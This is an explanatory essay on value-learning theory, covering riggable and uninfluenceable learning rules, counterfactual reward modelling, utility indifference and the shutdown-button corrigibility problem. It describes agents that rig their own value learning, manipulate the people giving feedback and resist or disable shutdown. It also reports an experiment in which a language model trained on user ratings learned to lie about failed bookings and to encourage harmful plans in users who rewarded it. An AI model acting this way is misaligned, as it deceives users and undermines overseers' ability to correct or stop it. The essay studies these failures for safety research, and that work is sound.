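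Before the toss, the agent can invert the result. This swaps the two utility functions but not the sides, so the agent plays white while wanting white to fail, or plays black while wanting white to win. The rule is unriggable because each function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent inverts. But losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one. If the agent wins half its games when it tries to win and loses 99 in 100 when it tries to lose, then, ignoring draws, inverting raises its expected score from 0.5 to 0.99. It therefore inverts the result and plays to lose, which is the reverse of what its designer wanted.

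The chess rule fails Armstrong's stronger condition from 2015, though neither paper checks this. Let F be the fact that the coin lands heads, which the agent's choice does not affect. Given heads, the utility function that rewards a white win has probability 1 if the agent leaves the result alone and 0 if the agent inverts it. The stronger condition requires both probabilities to equal P(C(u) | F), which is impossible. The original condition compares only the averages over heads and tails, which are one half whether or not the agent inverts the result.

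Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggests an analogy with statistics. An uninfluenceable rule is like a treatment that has no effect on any individual, and an unriggable rule is like one whose average effect is zero. In the chess case, inverting changes the agent's goal in every game, but the changes cancel out on average.

An agent may also randomise its values to avoid waiting for a person to settle them. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes an agent that can either wait for a human to confirm the correct utility function or pick one at random. The two possible utility functions are equally likely under either method, so a rule that accepts both methods is unriggable. In Cake or Death, an undecided agent could raise its expected score from 1.5 to 2 by asking the programmer or by tossing a coin. If asking lowered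 its score at all, the agent would toss the coin. A rule that accepts only the programmer's answer removes this option.

### From unriggable back to uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse (Theorem 4), although the chess case seems to show that an unriggable rule can be very different from an uninfluenceable one. For any unriggable rule, they construct an uninfluenceable one, along with a new set of environments and a new prior. This construction preserves the agent's predictions about what it will observe and its utility estimate after every complete history. The two rules therefore have the same composite utility function and lead to the same optimal behaviour.

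For the child who considers all four environments equally likely, one such construction uses the original environments but gives them strange utility functions.

| Environment | Utility function that the new η assigns | Score with U<sub>B</sub> = 10 and U<sub>D</sub> = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| BB | 3/2 U<sub>B</sub> − 1/2 U<sub>D</sub> | 14.5 |
| BD | 1/2 U<sub>B</sub> + 1/2 U<sub>D</sub> | 5.5 |
| DB | 1/2 U<sub>B</sub> + 1/2 U<sub>D</sub> | 5.5 |
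| DD | 3/2 U<sub>D</sub> − 1/2 U<sub>B</sub> | −3.5 |

If the mother says "banker", the child considers BB and BD equally likely, so its utility estimate is

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac32 U_B-\tfrac12 U_D\right)+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 U_B+\tfrac12 U_D\right)=U_B$$

In numbers, (14.5 + 5.5) ÷ 2 = 10, which is the banker's score. If she says "doctor", DB and DD remain, and (5.5 − 3.5) ÷ 2 = 1, which is the doctor's score. The father's answers work the same way.

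This lets us describe the child as learning a fact about its environment, though not one that anyone had in mind. In BB, the supposedly correct utility function counts the banker's score one and a half times and subtracts half the doctor's. Other assignments work equally well. We could assign 2U<sub>B</sub> to BB, 2U<sub>D</sub> to DD and zero to the other two, since half of 2U<sub>B</sub> plus half of zero is again U<sub>B</sub>. We could not tell from the child's behaviour which assignment it was "really" learning about.

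*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a more natural equivalent. A ghost has already decided which career the child should follow, and it will possess whichever parent the child asks. If the ghost is equally likely to favour either career, the four possible histories have the same probabilities as before, but both parents' answers now come from the ghost. If the child found the ghost's diary, they would learn the answer that either parent would give, so they would have no reason to prefer asking one over the other.

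Sometimes the construction needs impossible environments. Suppose the parents write down their answers, the child chooses whose answer will count, and then both answers are revealed. The child now knows which of the four environments it is in. In BD, η would have to assign the banker's function if the child had chosen the mother and the doctor's if it had chosen the father, which is a contradiction. Armstrong and colleagues avoid this by adding twelve environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. When all sixteen environments are equally likely, the effects of the impossible ones cancel out, and the child's predictions are the same as before.

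The theorem therefore does not guarantee that an agent with an unriggable rule is learning what its designer meant. The theorem also applies to the chess rule, if we allow environments where the coin lands one way if the agent inverts the result and the other way if it doesn't. The new rule is uninfluenceable over this larger set of environments, but it has the same composite utility function as the original rule, so the agent still loses on purpose.

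### When an agent sacrifices reward with certainty

An unriggable rule protects the agent from one kind of failure. Under such a rule, a policy that maximises the composite utility function never sacrifices reward with certainty (Proposition 6 of the paper).

To prove this, suppose that the agent's best policy, π\*, is sure to score lower than another policy, π, on every candidate. Each candidate then has a threshold above every score that π\* might get and below every score that π might get. If the agent ends up with a mixture of candidates, mixing their thresholds in the same proportions gives a threshold that is still above the score of π\* and below the score of π. Under an unriggable rule, both policies lead to the same expected mixture and so to the same expected threshold. Policy π is therefore worth more than this threshold and π\* less, so π\* cannot be the best policy.

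The child's penalty of 1 for asking the mother illustrates how the proof works. By the banker's function, asking the mother scores 9 and asking the father scores 10, so we can set a threshold between them at 9.5. By the doctor's function, the scores are 0 and 1, so we can set the threshold at 0.5. If all four environments are equally likely, the expected threshold is 5 for either parent. Asking the mother is worth (9 + 0) ÷ 2 = 4.5 and asking the father is worth (10 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5.5, so the child asks the father. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the thresholds are 9.5 for the mother and 0.5 for the father. The two parents no longer share a threshold, and the child makes the sacrifice by asking the mother.

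*Reward function learning* also shows that an agent with an unriggable rule can score each reward by its utility estimate at the time, because it expects the same total as if it waited for its final estimate. A robot that cooks two pizzas while undecided between cooking and washing can give them half weight, and does not have to visit a lever afterwards to justify having cooked them.

Proposition 6 offers no protection in the chess case, where the two utility functions always add up to 1. A policy that scores lower on one scores higher on the other, so the agent cannot sacrifice reward under both utility functions.

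According to Theorem 7, a rule is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its utility functions makes the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each candidate with another utility function but leaves the evidence rule unchanged. It must also preserve mixtures, so an equal mixture of two candidates becomes an equal mixture of their replacements.

The proof constructs a suitable relabelling. If a rule is riggable, there must be a point at which two actions lead to different expected estimates. For the child who knows both answers, those actions are asking the mother and asking the father, and the construction gives these replacements:

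| Utility function | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement for the banker's | 1 | 2 |
| Replacement for the doctor's | −1 | 0 |

If the child asks the mother, it adopts the replacement for the banker's function and scores 1. If it asks the father, it adopts the replacement for the doctor's function and scores 0. It therefore asks the mother, although asking the father is worth one point more under both functions.

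These replacements are artificial, and a designer would be unlikely to choose them. A riggable rule might cause no trouble with its actual candidate utility functions, for instance if they were all equally easy to satisfy. But that depends on the particular candidates, so a designer who adds or rescales one would have to check the rule again.

### Uninfluenceable rules that learn the wrong thing

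An uninfluenceable rule may depend on the wrong fact. Suppose an agent could ask either an adult, who has a settled opinion, or an infant, who answers at random. *Reward function learning* notes that "ask the adult", "ask the infant" and "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" are all uninfluenceable rules. A rule that never learns anything is uninfluenceable too.

An uninfluenceable learning rule prevents an agent from changing which utility function counts as correct, but does not stop it from manipulating people to score well by that function. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines a rule that always gives probability 1 to a function that counts how often the agent's human teacher smiles. The agent cannot influence this rule, but it has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. The commenter concludes that the definition of uninfluenceable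 needs further constraints to keep the teacher's mind separate from the rest of the environment. The example seems right, though the fault lies in the utility function rather than in how the agent learns it.

The condition is also hard to meet in practice. *Reward function learning* observes that nearly anything involving human feedback is riggable, because the agent's actions affect the feedback. It suggests that designers might accept a little rigging in exchange for other benefits. Armstrong and colleagues add that a rule people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, a designer must define many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" or a "parent".

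### Answers as evidence

One objection is that an agent has no reason to steer answers it treats only as evidence. This is correct in simple cases. Suppose the child believes that one career really is right for it, with a probability of one half for each, and that each parent independently identifies the right one 80 per cent of the time. Hearing "banker" from the mother would raise the probability of banking to 0.8, and hearing "doctor" would lower it to 0.2. The two answers are equally likely, and the same holds for the father, so the expected probability is one half whichever parent the child asks.

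The mother's diary causes no trouble here. When the child reads that she would say "banker", it immediately raises its probability that banking is right to 0.8, and hearing her say it adds nothing. The father's answer could then move the probability to about 0.94 or back to 0.5, but the average would still be 0.8. If the child paid the mother to say "banker", she would say it whether or not banking was right, so the probability would stay at 0.5.

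This child's rule is uninfluenceable. Each environment now includes a fact about which career is right, η depends on that fact, and the parents' answers matter only as evidence about the environment. So a properly probabilistic value learner fits the definition, but someone still has to write down its rule. The example assumes that there is a fact about the right career and that the parents are 80 per cent reliable. A designer would need to supply equivalents of both for human values in general.

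*Learning and manipulating learning* argues that observable facts do not establish preferences without a further assumption about how the two are connected. Asking people what they prefer does not simply supply that assumption. In a discussion under *Reward function learning*, the post's author says that three things happen when an AI asks: the AI learns something about the person's preferences, the person learns something about them too, and the person forms new preferences. The author considers forming new preferences essential because human preferences are contradictory and incomplete, but it also gives the AI an opportunity to manipulate the person.

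Another participant in the discussion proposes separating learning from acting. People would rate how good some possible situations are, and one part of the AI would learn from those ratings to predict how good other situations are. It would request ratings where they would be most informative, and would never expect a series of questions to change any score on average. The post's author replies that this last requirement is the definition of an unriggable rule. If so, the proposal has the same limits as other unriggable rules. The chess agent, for example, does not expect to change the probability of either utility function on average, yet it ends up with the wrong one in every game.

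Commenters on *Uninfluenceable learning agents* disagree about whether people's values already exist for η to learn. One argues that a person's values are already implicit in the algorithm their brain runs, and that favoring simple explanations should identify the correct interpretation. Another accepts this for everyday preferences, such as having a nice time, but thinks that coherent preferences about the long-term future emerge only after a long process of reflection. On that view, a rule based on people's considered preferences depends on reflection that has not happened yet, and an agent that talks to them in the meantime can affect the outcome. Armstrong and colleagues suggest basing the rule instead on what people would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy, since the agent's actual actions cannot change that.

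## Learning from facts the agent cannot change

Armstrong and colleagues introduce the default-policy idea with an envelope that holds a utility function. A designer could give a new agent any of these instructions:

- Maximise the utility function that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago.
- Maximise the one that someone will write in it an hour from now.
- Maximise the one that someone would have written in it an hour from now if nobody had switched you on.

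An agent that properly follows the first instruction has an uninfluenceable learning rule. It can open the envelope, but it cannot change what the writer did an hour ago. The second instruction gives a highly riggable rule, because the agent can write down an easy utility function itself. The third gives an uninfluenceable rule. The agent can get to the envelope first and write its own message, but that message is not evidence of what the envelope would have contained without the agent.

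The third instruction, unlike the first, doesn't require the writer to decide anything before the agent starts work, but the agent has to infer what someone would have written in a situation that never arose.

### Turning any learning rule into an uninfluenceable one

The third instruction is a case of a general method. The designer starts with any learning rule P(U | h), however riggable, and chooses a default policy π<sub>0</sub>. For each environment μ, the method then sets

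$$P(U\mid \eta_{\pi_0},\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid \pi_0,\mu)\,P(U\mid h)$$

Here P(h | π<sub>0</sub>, μ) is the probability that the complete history h would occur in μ if the agent followed the default policy. The sum is the average probability that the original rule would give to U under that policy. This average is the η that an uninfluenceable rule needs. The agent's actual history now matters only as evidence about which environment it is in.

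The default policy need not be inaction, and in the parental-advice example it could be any of the policies below. The table gives the probability each policy assigns to the banker's function in the four environments, where the first letter is the mother's answer and the second is the father's. The last row assumes that the original rule gives each career a probability of one half if the child asks nobody.

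| Default policy | BB | BD | DB | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin to choose a parent | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ask nobody | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each of the four policies produces a different uninfluenceable rule. Under the first, the father's answer is only evidence about what the mother would say. If the child thinks its parents agree nine times in ten and that both answers are equally likely, hearing "doctor" from the father makes it 90 per cent sure of the doctor's function. If it considers all four environments equally likely, it learns nothing from the father's answer. Under the last policy the child never learns anything, so a designer who chooses inaction as the default needs to check that people would have expressed their values without the agent's help.

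The method removes the failures in the earlier examples. In one, the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and loses one point by asking the mother. If the default is "ask the mother", the banker's function is correct whichever parent the child asks. The child then scores 9 by asking the mother and 10 by asking the father, so it no longer gives up a point to ask the mother. For the chess agent, the default can be to leave the coin toss alone. If the coin lands heads, the agent then wants white to win whether or not it inverts the result, so it gains nothing by inverting it.

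### A small test on a grid

In their 2020 paper, Armstrong and colleagues compared a standard agent with a counterfactual one on a grid four squares wide and three high. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point, and the mother is two squares east of it. The square north of the start holds money, worth 10 by the banker's function, and the square south of it holds a stethoscope, worth 1 by the doctor's. Each move subtracts 0.1 under both. An agent asks a parent by entering the parent's square, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope or walks into a wall.

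The standard agent gives each career a probability of one half until the first parent names one, and then adopts that career. The counterfactual agent uses a converted version of this rule, with a default policy of moving east three times. That policy takes it to the mother and then into a wall, so under the converted rule the mother's answer is the correct one. Both agents used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each action is worth in each state. The results are averages over 1,000 runs of each set-up.

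| What the agent believes at the start | Standard agent's policy | Standard agent's own estimate | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Visits the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
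| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Visits the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent asks the mother a question even though it already knows what she will say. Its rule counts her answer only once she has given it, so the agent takes five moves to reach money that is one move away. Going straight north would be better under both functions. The counterfactual agent goes straight north because it only needs to know what the mother would say.

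The second case resembles the sophisticated Cake or Death problem. If the standard agent asked, it would become certain of the doctor's function and could score at most a little under 1. If it stays undecided, it can count the money at half value and score 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. The agent knows that either parent would endorse the doctor's function, and by that function it has wasted a move. The counterfactual agent goes south immediately.

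When all four combinations are equally likely, the rule is unriggable but not uninfluenceable. The standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. Scored by the mother's answer, it gets 9.7 if both parents say "banker", 0.7 if both say "doctor", and −0.3 in each of the two cases where they disagree, because it then collects the wrong object. Its average is (9.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3) ÷ 4 = 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother and averages (9.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 5.0.

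The counterfactual agent only just finds it worthwhile to go and ask the mother. Taking the money without asking anyone would be worth 4.9 to it, so if she stood one square further away, it would not ask her either. An uninfluenceable rule removes the agent's motive to choose the answer, but the agent still weighs the value of an answer against the effort of getting it.

When the parents always agree, the original rule is already uninfluenceable and the conversion changes nothing.

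### How much depends on the mother

The scores in the table's last two columns depend on Armstrong and colleagues' choice to treat the converted rule as the correct one, which makes the mother the authority. Nothing in the child's situation requires this choice. If the designer had chosen the father instead, the standard agent's policy in the third case would be exactly right, with a true score of 5.2, and the agent that visits the mother would average only 2.25 when scored by the father's answers. If the designer meant that whichever parent the child asks first settles the matter, the standard agent's own estimate of 5.2 would be its true score, which is better than 5.0.

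The standard agent's failures in the first two cases do not depend on which parent's answer counts. In the first, its detour loses 0.4 under both functions. In the second, both parents say "doctor", so it takes the wrong object either way. These results are more convincing than the third, which shows what the agent loses if the designer intended the mother's answer to count. The converted agent does well in the third case because its default policy contains that intention.

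This was an early test in a very simple world. The agents received the four possible environments and their probabilities in advance, and one can work out every score in the table by hand. Beyond those calculations, the experiment shows that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the bad policies by itself. It did so slowly in the third case, perhaps because the competing policies have nearly the same value.

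### Two designs on a causal diagram

The 2021 revision of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* compares the counterfactual method, which it calls "counterfactual RF" (for "reward function"), with a more direct one, which it calls "direct learning". Armstrong and colleagues call these designs counterfactual and uninfluenceable reward modelling, and count both as uninfluenceable by their own definition. The revision's reward functions score single states of the world rather than complete histories.

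The paper analyses each design with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and separate symbols mark the agent's decisions and rewards. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. If every path from the variable to a reward passes through the agent's later decisions, the agent's only possible reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative.

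The diagram for direct learning contains these arrows:

- The user's intended reward function points to every reward, and to the data that the user provides, such as answers or corrections.
- The agent's actions point to the state of the world, which points to the rewards.
- The agent's actions also point to the user's data, which the agent sees before it chooses its next action.

No arrow leads into the intended reward function, so the agent cannot change it. The data can affect the rewards only by informing the agent's next action. The agent may therefore want better data, but it has no reason to want data that favours an easy reward function.

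The counterfactual diagram has two copies of events. One contains the agent's actual actions and the states they lead to. The other contains the actions a safe default policy would have taken, the states that would have followed, and the reward function the user would then have given the agent. The rewards depend on the actual states and the hypothetical reward function. No arrow runs from an actual action to anything in the hypothetical copy, where the third envelope belongs.

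In the paper's example, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent visits, and the agent can also change the function by standing on certain other squares. A standard reinforcement learner sets the function to reward both objects and collects both. A direct learner visits the user as soon as possible to find out what the user wants. One counterfactual agent has the default policy of visiting the user and staying there. If it has already learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict the correction and start collecting diamonds.

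These conclusions depend on assumptions that a real system may not meet. For instance, the reward function or the user's data must not affect the world except through the agent's actions. If other people could read an agent's reward function, the agent might want to change that function to convince them that it would cooperate.

The main weakness of direct learning is that the designer has to specify how likely each piece of feedback is under each possible reward function. The agent cannot learn this connection from experience because it never observes the intended function. Designers often assume that people usually pick better options over worse ones, but this assumption does not hold when the agent has threatened the person or forged the message. In the earlier example, the child who bribed its mother drew no conclusion from her answer because its model accounted for the bribe. If the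 model had left out bribery, the child would have taken her answer as honest advice.

A counterfactual agent needs no such statement. It has to predict which reward function its user would have chosen, and it can learn from observation how the user makes such choices, as long as the same causes operate in the actual and hypothetical worlds. According to the paper, both designs can require a lot of computation.

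### What the designer has to settle in advance

An agent with an uninfluenceable learning rule can also ignore people when they are right. A direct learner disregards a correction that is uninformative according to its model, even if the model is wrong. A counterfactual agent may disregard a correction that nobody would have made under the default policy. Suppose a household robot's default policy is to stand still. It starts to vacuum at night, and its owner tells it that quiet matters more than clean floors. If the robot had stood still, the owner would have had no reason to say so, and nobody would have asked. The robot may therefore disregard the remark, even if it is good evidence of what the owner would have said if asked.

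A similar trade-off arises when people can modify the rule while the agent is running, which almost always makes the rule riggable. The designer could apply the counterfactual method to the whole arrangement, including people's power to modify the rule. The resulting rule would be uninfluenceable, but it would follow the modifications people would have made under the default policy rather than the ones they actually make. The designer would gain protection against manipulation but lose some ability to correct the agent.

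Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromise rules that are "almost unriggable" and easier to modify. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* proposes adding a second design, in which the agent plans as if its learning process would never change, so it has no reason to prevent changes.

The designer must also define the default policy and the original rule in terms the agent can use. On the grid, "asking" means entering a square, and the parents are two fixed squares. Outside the grid, the agent would need to distinguish a question from a threat and a parent from a recording of one. Armstrong and colleagues connect this to the symbol grounding problem (how a system's internal symbols come to refer to things in the world) and leave it unsolved.

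The envelope instruction has similar gaps. If nobody had switched this agent on, its owners might have switched on a replacement, which might have written its own message in the envelope. The designer presumably wants to exclude that case, but the wording "if nobody had switched you on" does not.

Even with a precise definition, a real agent would have to estimate what someone would have said in a conversation that never took place, and neither it nor its designers could check the estimate directly. In the grid experiment, by contrast, each environment fixed the answer that each parent would give. Estimating the answer probably gets harder over time, as the agent's actions move the world further from what the default policy would have produced. A short default, such as one conversation at the start, would be easier to predict than a year of inaction, but it would capture less of what people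 later come to think.

An agent with a good rule has a reason to keep its evidence intact, because writing over the envelope may destroy clues to what the writer meant. But an agent with a bad model of the writer could follow the same rule faithfully and still pursue the wrong goal.

### People whose values change

The examples so far have assumed that the person consulted has an opinion for the agent to discover or predict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers people whose values change, partly because of what an AI system does. In its model, a person's cognitive state includes whatever affects how they judge events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. The system's actions can change the person's cognitive state as well as the outside world.

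In one example, a system can either show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob hates them at first, so being shown them is worth −100 to him and being left alone is worth 10. Seeing them once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each further showing is worth 100 to him. A system that adds up Bob's judgements as he makes them will convert him if it plans three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than 3 × 10.

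In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He will pursue this only if his assistant encourages him. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system. The objectives differ mainly in which of the person's reward functions they use to evaluate each moment. In the table, Bob has not yet seen any conspiracy theories, and the system looks at least three steps ahead except under the myopic objective.

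| Objective | Reward function that judges each moment | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The one the person has at that moment | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final | The one the person has at the end | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step |
| Initial | The one the person had at the start | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Natural shifts | The one the person would have had by then without the system | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
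| Constrained real-time | The one at that moment, but the system must not alter how the person's values develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | The one at that moment, with no thought for later moments | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Privileged | One that the designer regards as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable one must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

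The natural-shifts objective, with inaction as the default policy, is the closest to the counterfactual method. It protects Bob, who would never have become a conspiracy theorist on his own. But Derek would have stayed ambitious, so the objective evaluates every moment with his ambitious reward function. As a result, the assistant talks him into a life that he then dislikes at every step.

The assistant would score Derek's life by the same function whatever he came to say about it, so it has not steered its evidence. It changed Derek because that function favoured his becoming a poet, and becoming a poet happens to change him. An agent with a fixed standard can still change people, as in the earlier case of the agent rewarded for its teacher's smiles.

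Some readers may think the assistant was right to encourage Derek, since his ambition never depended on being happy. Carroll and colleagues consider the outcome undesirable but acknowledge that this is a value judgement.

The constrained real-time objective avoids both outcomes by forbidding influence, but it leads only to inaction in most of the paper's examples. ParetoUD permits influence that every reachable version of the person would accept, but it too may allow only inaction. It can also rule out sensible learning when applied to a value learner's candidate utility functions instead of a person's successive selves. In the earlier example, an agent that finds out which function is correct and then maximises it scores 1 by that function and −2 by the other. This policy has an expected score of −0.5 under each function taken separately, while inaction scores 0 under both, so the policy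 would fail ParetoUD's test.

### Is there a settled fact to learn?

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has a single "true reward function", and argue that designers could not find it even if it existed. One way is to infer it from what people say and do, but this requires an accurate model of human bias, which nobody knows how to build reliably. The other is to ask people who are fully informed, calm and impartial, but nobody can put people in that condition.

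An uninfluenceable rule does not strictly need a true reward function. The third envelope would have contained something definite, even if the person was confused when they wrote it or would have written something else a week later. The counterfactual method therefore gives the agent a fact to learn even when the person's values don't provide one. It is still an open question why the agent should follow the values someone would have had under the default policy, especially if it could have helped them think more clearly.

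The mathematics does not settle that question. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has chosen how to score complete histories of a person's changing values, an agent with one ordinary reward function can maximize that score, provided that its state includes the whole history. This is the same construction as forming a composite utility function from a learning rule, and it works equally well whether the designer chose a good scoring rule or a bad one.

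They also give a reason to think that no formula will make the choice for every case. An AI personal trainer can encourage a tired user, Diana, to exercise. She hates being encouraged while she is tired, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants the trainer to encourage her again, even when she is tired. Many people would approve of what happens to Diana and object to what happens to Bob. But the numbers are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on the reward functions and how they change must treat the two alike.

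Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might capture what makes the cases different, such as whether the system deceived the user, but they think designers will rarely manage to include everything relevant. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count when preferences change. For a value learner, however, designers have to build this kind of judgement into the learning rule before the agent starts.

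### Language models that learned to steer feedback

In experiments, training on user feedback has produced steering. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage harmful plans in users who would reward this, even when they made up only 2 per cent of users, and to give the others appropriate advice. Adding safety training did little to reduce the behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Other language models played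 the users, so the experiment does not measure how often real people would give exploitable feedback. *Position* (2026), a paper on optimising language models for well-being, cites OpenAI's withdrawals of overly flattering updates as a sign that the problem also occurs in deployed systems, though flattery is a milder fault than targeted deception.

Training makes behaviour that earned good ratings more likely in these language models. They are not value learners in the sense used here, because they do not hold probabilities over candidate utility functions or score histories by a learning rule. Their situation still resembles the second envelope, because the ratings that shape them come from people they have already had a chance to influence.

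## Making an agent indifferent to changes of its values

Armstrong did not know how to build a value learner that met the stronger form of his condition on learning rules. The rest of his 2015 paper describes a cruder agent, which holds no probabilities over utility functions. It maximises one function, u, until a signal switches it to another, v. Compensating terms then cancel whatever the agent expected to gain or lose by the change, so it has no reason to cause or prevent the signal, a property called indifference.

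The idea of indifference came from the problem of switching an AI off. A capable AI will work out that it has an off button and may take control of the button before doing anything suspicious. The wiki page *utility indifference* credits Armstrong with the first proposed solution, in an earlier technical report, but adds that it did not succeed. One suggested remedy was to make the AI believe that nobody would ever press the button. Armstrong objects that this belief is hard to define and that false beliefs could have unpredictable effects in a powerful system.

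One design changes an AI's values to make it indifferent to whether a button works. The button sends a signal along a wire, where a random event almost always lets the signal through but very rarely blocks it. The designer adjusts the utility function so that the AI values a world where the signal gets through exactly as much as the matching world where the event blocks it. The AI then behaves as if the signal could never get through, although all its beliefs are accurate.

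### The compensating terms

The version for changing values uses the same wire. Before the signal, the agent maximises u + C, where C is a constant. When the signal arrives, the agent starts to maximise

$$v - E(v \mid u\to v) + E(u \mid u\to u) + C$$

- u→v is the event that the signal gets through. E(v | u→v) is the score the agent expects by v after the change. Subtracting it means that the agent gains nothing by moving to a function that is easy to satisfy.
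- u→u is the very unlikely event that something on the wire blocks the signal for good. E(u | u→u) is the score the agent would then have expected by u. Adding it repays the agent for what it gives up.
- C is the compensation left over from earlier changes. It starts at zero.

Suppose the agent expects a utility of 6 under u if the signal fails and 2 under v if it gets through. After the change it maximises v − 2 + 6, or v + 4, and expects 2 + 4 = 6, as before. Adding 4 to every outcome does not change which action is best, so the agent now acts to maximise v alone. If a later signal replaces v with a function w, under which the agent expects 9, it will maximise w − 9 + 2 + 4 = w − 3 and still expect 6. The formula requires the utility of reachable outcomes to be bounded, since otherwise the expectations might be infinite.

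Armstrong's theorem states that the agent acts purely to maximise u before the signal and purely to maximise v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. It rests on three lemmas:

- If the agent can choose between becoming a v-maximiser and becoming a w-maximiser, and the choice makes no difference to u, it does not mind which it becomes.
- If the agent will soon maximise v and can make v easier or harder to satisfy without affecting u, it has no reason to do either.
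- If the agent can gain a certain amount of u now or a larger amount later, it waits for the larger amount, even when it knows that it will have stopped caring about u by then.

In all the proofs, v and E(v | u→v) cancel in expectation, whatever v is and however easy it has become to satisfy. Only E(u | u→u) remains, so the agent tries to make that term large.

The third lemma has the oddest consequence. Suppose the agent can gain 3 today or 5 next week, as measured by u, and a signal will change its utility function to v tomorrow. The term is 3 if the agent acts today and 5 if it waits, because an agent that still cared about u next week would collect the 5. The agent therefore waits, becomes a v-maximiser tomorrow, and never collects either gain.

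The compensation applies only to changes that arrive through the signal the agent's designer programmed. If an intruder tries to rewrite the utility function in some other way, the agent still has its usual reason to resist.

### Damage that the compensation hides

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a paper that Armstrong co-wrote, looked for problems with indifference in a simple shutdown case. An agent is corrigible if it does not resist its operators' attempts to correct it or shut it down. The paper sets five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button:

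- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to cause the press.
- It builds helpers and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- In other respects, it pursues its normal utility function.

A fixed reward for shutting down does not work. If the agent expects a utility of 6 from its normal work and the reward is 2, it has a reason to keep people from pressing the shutdown button. If the reward is 9, it has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by deliberately doing harm to alarm its programmers. Even a reward of 6 would be right only temporarily, because a stroke of luck could make normal work more valuable, so the reward has to change with the utility the agent expects from that work.

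In the paper's version, the agent takes an action a, and then the programmers either press the button or leave it alone. Let u be the normal utility function and v one that rewards a safe shutdown. If the programmers press the button, the agent maximises v + f(a), where

$$f(a) = E(u \mid \text{no press}, a) - E(v \mid \text{press}, a)$$

This makes the agent's prospects the same with or without a press, so it considers only E(u | no press, a) when choosing its first action.

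The paper's main objection concerns an agent that is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. The software can stop the machines safely when someone presses the button, or it can ignore the button. With some invented numbers, suppose that the safe version takes slightly longer to write:

| Software | u if nobody presses | v if someone presses | Compensation f(a) | Total if someone presses |
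|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the machines | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent writes the version that ignores the button. It would do so even if this saved very little and the result were very bad as measured by v, because the compensation always covers the damage. For the same reason, the agent will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to keep its own shutdown mechanism working or to build helpers that have one. Armstrong adds that it might dismantle the button for raw materials.

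This follows from indifference. A pure u-maximiser would take the extra 0.1, so an agent that, before the button is pressed, behaves exactly like a pure u-maximiser must take it too. Soares and colleagues see a conflict here between requiring the agent to build only obedient helpers and requiring it to pursue its normal function otherwise. Someone would have to decide how much normal work the agent should give up to remain easy to shut down.

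The two 2015 papers do not quite agree on whether Armstrong's version of indifference has this problem. According to *Corrigibility*, it avoids the failure but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, so the agent accepts bad gambles. Armstrong lists the failure as a problem for his approach and suggests that a small change might fix it. He also says that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and calls this a feature that indifference requires. His theorem supports the view that his approach has the failure, since a pure u-maximiser has no use for equipment that only v needs.

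### Pressing the button after bad luck

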